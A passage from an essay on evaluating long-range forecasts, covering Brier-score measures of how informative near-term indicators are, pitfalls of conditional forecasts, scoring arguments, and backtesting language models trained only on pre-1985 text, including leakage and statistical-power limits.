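The Brier score offers a way to weigh the two considerations. If the forecasts in a tree are correct, learning whether the near event happened improves the expected Brier score on the distant question by

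p(1 − p)d²

where p is the probability of the near event and d is the gap between the two conditional forecasts. A 50% chance and a gap of 35 points, as in the software example, are worth 0.031. An event with a 0.1% chance is worth only 0.0008, even with a gap of 90 points.

Both measures are calculated from forecasts, so they show which questions forecasters believe are informative, and forecasters may be wrong. If everyone wrongly thinks that success on a software test leads to explosive growth, a question about that test will get an excellent evidence ratio. Their agreement even improves the ratio, because it makes the spread smaller. Karger and colleagues propose giving teams some practice with known right answers by starting them on games like Battleship, where a computer can work out the best question to ask.

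In 2030, organisers can score the forecasts of the software test and check whether people changed their minds as they said they would. They can't yet score the 45% forecast for growth by 2045, and they will never be able to score the forecast that was conditional on the outcome that didn't happen.

An indicator is more informative when competing views disagree more about how likely it is. Someone might give equal weight to two theories, one implying a 30% chance of disaster by 2100 and the other 2%, which makes their overall forecast 16%. If the first theory gives an indicator an 80% chance and the second gives it 20%, seeing it happen raises the overall forecast to 24%. If the theories give it 60% and 50%, the forecast rises only to 17%. The second case looks more like the 2022 tournament, where the two sides on AI risk largely agreed about the shorter-run indicators.

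Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects a mask mandate only if an epidemic gets very bad. The forecaster may sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, while believing that masks save lives. This is harmless if the mandate is used only as a warning sign, but a government that read the forecast as advice would wrongly conclude that a mandate increases deaths.

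Organisers could grade explanations as well as forecasts. Karger and colleagues propose scoring an argument by how much it improves other people's Brier scores. If reading it moves someone from 40% to 60% on an event that then happens, their score improves from 0.36 to 0.16, and the argument scores 0.20. An argument that persuades people of something false loses points. Because the method still needs a resolved question, it can reward arguments about 2100 only through their effect on nearer forecasts, but organisers might learn from it which ways of thinking about a subject improve forecasts.

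### Decades that are already over

Developers could train a language model from scratch only on text written through 1985, ask it about the next ten years, and score its answers immediately because the outcomes are already known. Some small models trained only on old text exist. This approach would use real history, unlike simulated worlds, and would grade forecasts against what happened, unlike the other substitutes.

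Developers could test transfer from months to a decade without a ten-year wait by making two copies of a model whose training text stops at the end of 1985. Both copies would receive the news from 1986, but only one would be trained on short-term questions that resolved during that year, with a score after each. Both would then forecast events in 1996. The copies need the same news because otherwise the trained one might do better just because it had more information about 1986.

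The first difficulty is finding enough text. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of it, mostly from the web, which hardly existed before the mid-1990s. Older text is largely in books, newspapers and journals that someone has to scan, often with errors, and what survives in digital form isn't a fair sample of what people knew. A model trained on it would probably be much weaker than current ones. If it forecast 1996 badly, its weakness might explain the failure more than the difficulty of forecasting that decade. Comparing the two copies avoids some of this problem, but a weak model might be unable to learn skills that a stronger one could transfer.

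Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. A 1970 novel may come with a 2005 introduction, and a scanned newspaper may have the wrong date. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions using examples, and examples written by a modern model may contain facts or attitudes from after the cutoff. Excluding suspicious documents leaves even less text to train on.

Questions written with hindsight can reveal their own answers. Somebody writing questions today about 1985–1995 will think of the fall of the Berlin Wall and the spread of the internet, and a model might learn that the dramatic events it is asked about usually happened. One remedy is to use questions that people asked at the time, such as Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations, although many of those are too vague to score. Another is to ask the same question about every country or product in an old set of statistics,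 including those where little changed. Developers can also introduce hindsight when they choose a model, because trying twenty versions and keeping the one that does best on 1995 uses the known outcomes. To avoid this, they would need to set some decades aside and test on them only after choosing the final version.

The years from 1900 to 2020 contain only twelve non-overlapping decades, so there are few to set aside. Starting a new ten-year forecast every year gives more forecasts, but neighbouring ones share nine of their ten years. Asking thousands of questions about each decade helps less than their number suggests, because a world war or an oil crisis affects many of the answers at once.

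If the outcomes of n questions have a pairwise correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 questions about the same decade are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and adding more questions about that decade would never raise the total above 20. Telling a 1% monthly default rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 30 independent ten-year questions, so even this distinction would require data from more than one decade. Twelve decades with 1,000 questions each would provide the equivalent of about 235 independent questions.

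The same arithmetic limits the transfer experiment. Suppose practice on short questions improves the ten-year Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the improvement varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the same correlation of 0.05. With questions from one decade, the standard error would be 0.022, too large to distinguish the improvement from zero. With questions from twelve decades, it would fall to about 0.0065, small enough to detect the improvement clearly. But developers would need twelve pairs of models, and the earliest would have to learn from text written before 1900, which is much scarcer.

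Training on ten-year outcomes would be harder still. A model could forecast 1910 from 1900, learn what happened, then forecast 1920, and so on. It would get only about eleven rounds of feedback before a final test, and some of that feedback would come from a time when empires ruled much of the world and coal was the main fuel. History offers more varied examples for subjects in which countries or products follow fairly separate paths, such as birth rates and technology costs, so those are the best subjects to start with.
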